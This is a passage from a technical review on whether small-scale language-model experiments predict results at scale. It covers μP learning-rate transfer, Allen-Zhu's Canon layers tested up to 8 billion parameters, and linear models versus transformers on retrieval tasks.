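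Weight decay can provide this. It shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay, and the relative change in the weights settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If μP divides $\eta$ by 16 and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, the relative change becomes four times too small, but multiplying $\lambda$ by 16 at the same time keeps it the same. In the experiments, the learning rate carried over well only when $\lambda$ was increased in this way. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes early training gentler, and that a stronger warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research in which μP helped mainly in the early stages.

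A prediction derived for infinitely wide networks was useful at a billion parameters, but the original derivation covers only a short part of training. Kosson and colleagues attribute this to batches that are large relative to the network's width, which does not happen in the infinite-width limit.

### Testing synthetic predictions at 8 billion parameters

The most direct test of transfer concerns a change to the transformer's architecture. In 2025, Allen-Zhu designed five synthetic tasks to compare architectures in small models: following chains of links, finding everything that a given item depends on, storing facts from invented biographies, calculating nested expressions modulo 23, and learning a hierarchical artificial language. The models do not write out intermediate steps.

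These tasks led Allen-Zhu to add what he calls Canon layers, which mix each vector $h_t$ with those of the three preceding tokens:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the weights $w_0$ to $w_3$ are learned in training. A Canon layer supplies information about the previous token directly, whereas an induction circuit needs a separate attention head to do this. On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers at least doubled the number of links a transformer could follow. But when Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, a common scale in academic research, the benefit was hard to detect. Changing the random seed alone could shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points.

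In a follow-up, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000. The table compares transformers with and without Canon layers. MMLU is a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving. The last column gives the share of training text saved when a model with Canon layers is trained only until it matches the final MMLU score of the model without them.

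| Parameters, training tokens | Average of 13 tests: plain | With Canon | MMLU: plain | With Canon | Text saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |

The modified model had the higher 13-test average in all eight comparisons at equal learning rates. This is good evidence that a small synthetic experiment correctly predicted an improvement that did not show up in an earlier experiment on real text, even though the earlier experiment used much more compute. However, the modified models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so Canon layers may not account for all of the improvement. Allen-Zhu was testing his own prediction, and he varied the learning rate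 instead of repeating runs with new seeds. He also used better text, and more of it, than in the earlier experiment, and he cannot tell which of these changes made the benefit visible.

The synthetic tasks also predicted results for linear models, which summarise earlier text in a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every token. Gated linear attention (GLA) is a simple linear model, and Gated DeltaNet is more elaborate. In Allen-Zhu's improved versions, Gated DeltaNet scored up to 1.1 points higher than GLA on the 13-test average. With Canon layers, the two were within 0.3 points of each other at every size, as predicted from the small models. Not every prediction held, though. Canon layers never hurt performance in the small-scale study, but at 1.3 billion parameters they lowered the MMLU score of Mamba2, another linear model, from 45.4 to 43.1.

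### When equal loss hides different abilities

The large runs also give reason to doubt that loss alone is enough to compare architectures. Lourie and colleagues assume that it is enough when the training data are fixed, and they checked this on transformers with multiple-choice tests. At 8 billion parameters, Allen-Zhu's GLA with Canon layers had a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on WikiText than the plain transformer, 9.22 compared with 9.60, and a higher average score across 13 tests.

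But in another test, Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked for one of them. None of the 8-billion-parameter linear models got more than 68.2% right, while both transformers scored above 97%. The link between loss and ability may therefore hold among transformers but not between networks with different kinds of memory. The synthetic tasks had pointed to the linear models' weakness, since transformers could follow chains two to four times as long.

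A harder question required two steps. The models were told the birth years of three people, and that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. They then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Random guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. All the other models scored within 5 percentage points of guessing, even without the extra text.

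Transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters can learn longer chains almost perfectly if their training data contain many examples, so size and architecture are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Allen-Zhu recommends including such questions from early in training, although the 64 runs did not test this. Training small models directly on a task can show which architecture learns it more easily, but not whether a larger model will learn it from web text. The results apply only to models that had no later training and used far less computation than today's leading systems. Those systems can do much more than stories, sums and two-step questions, and Lourie and colleagues note that large pretrained models have become a basis for new discoveries in many sciences.

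### Internal mechanisms in larger models

The order in which models learn word statistics has held up best in larger models. Belrose and colleagues found the same order in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

The evidence that copying circuits exist in larger models is stronger than the evidence for what they contribute. OLMo-1B has attention heads that copy from earlier text. However, the best evidence that in-context learning depends on such heads comes from Olsson and colleagues, who removed them from small models without feed-forward layers. A large model may have other ways to use its context, so it may depend on these heads less than the small models do.

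Some estimates of complexity have been applied to much larger models than others. Compression bounds give meaningful guarantees for models with up to 70 billion parameters, whereas Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient in a language model with 3 million. Each estimate of the coefficient requires evaluating the model's loss many times, which takes more computation as the model grows.
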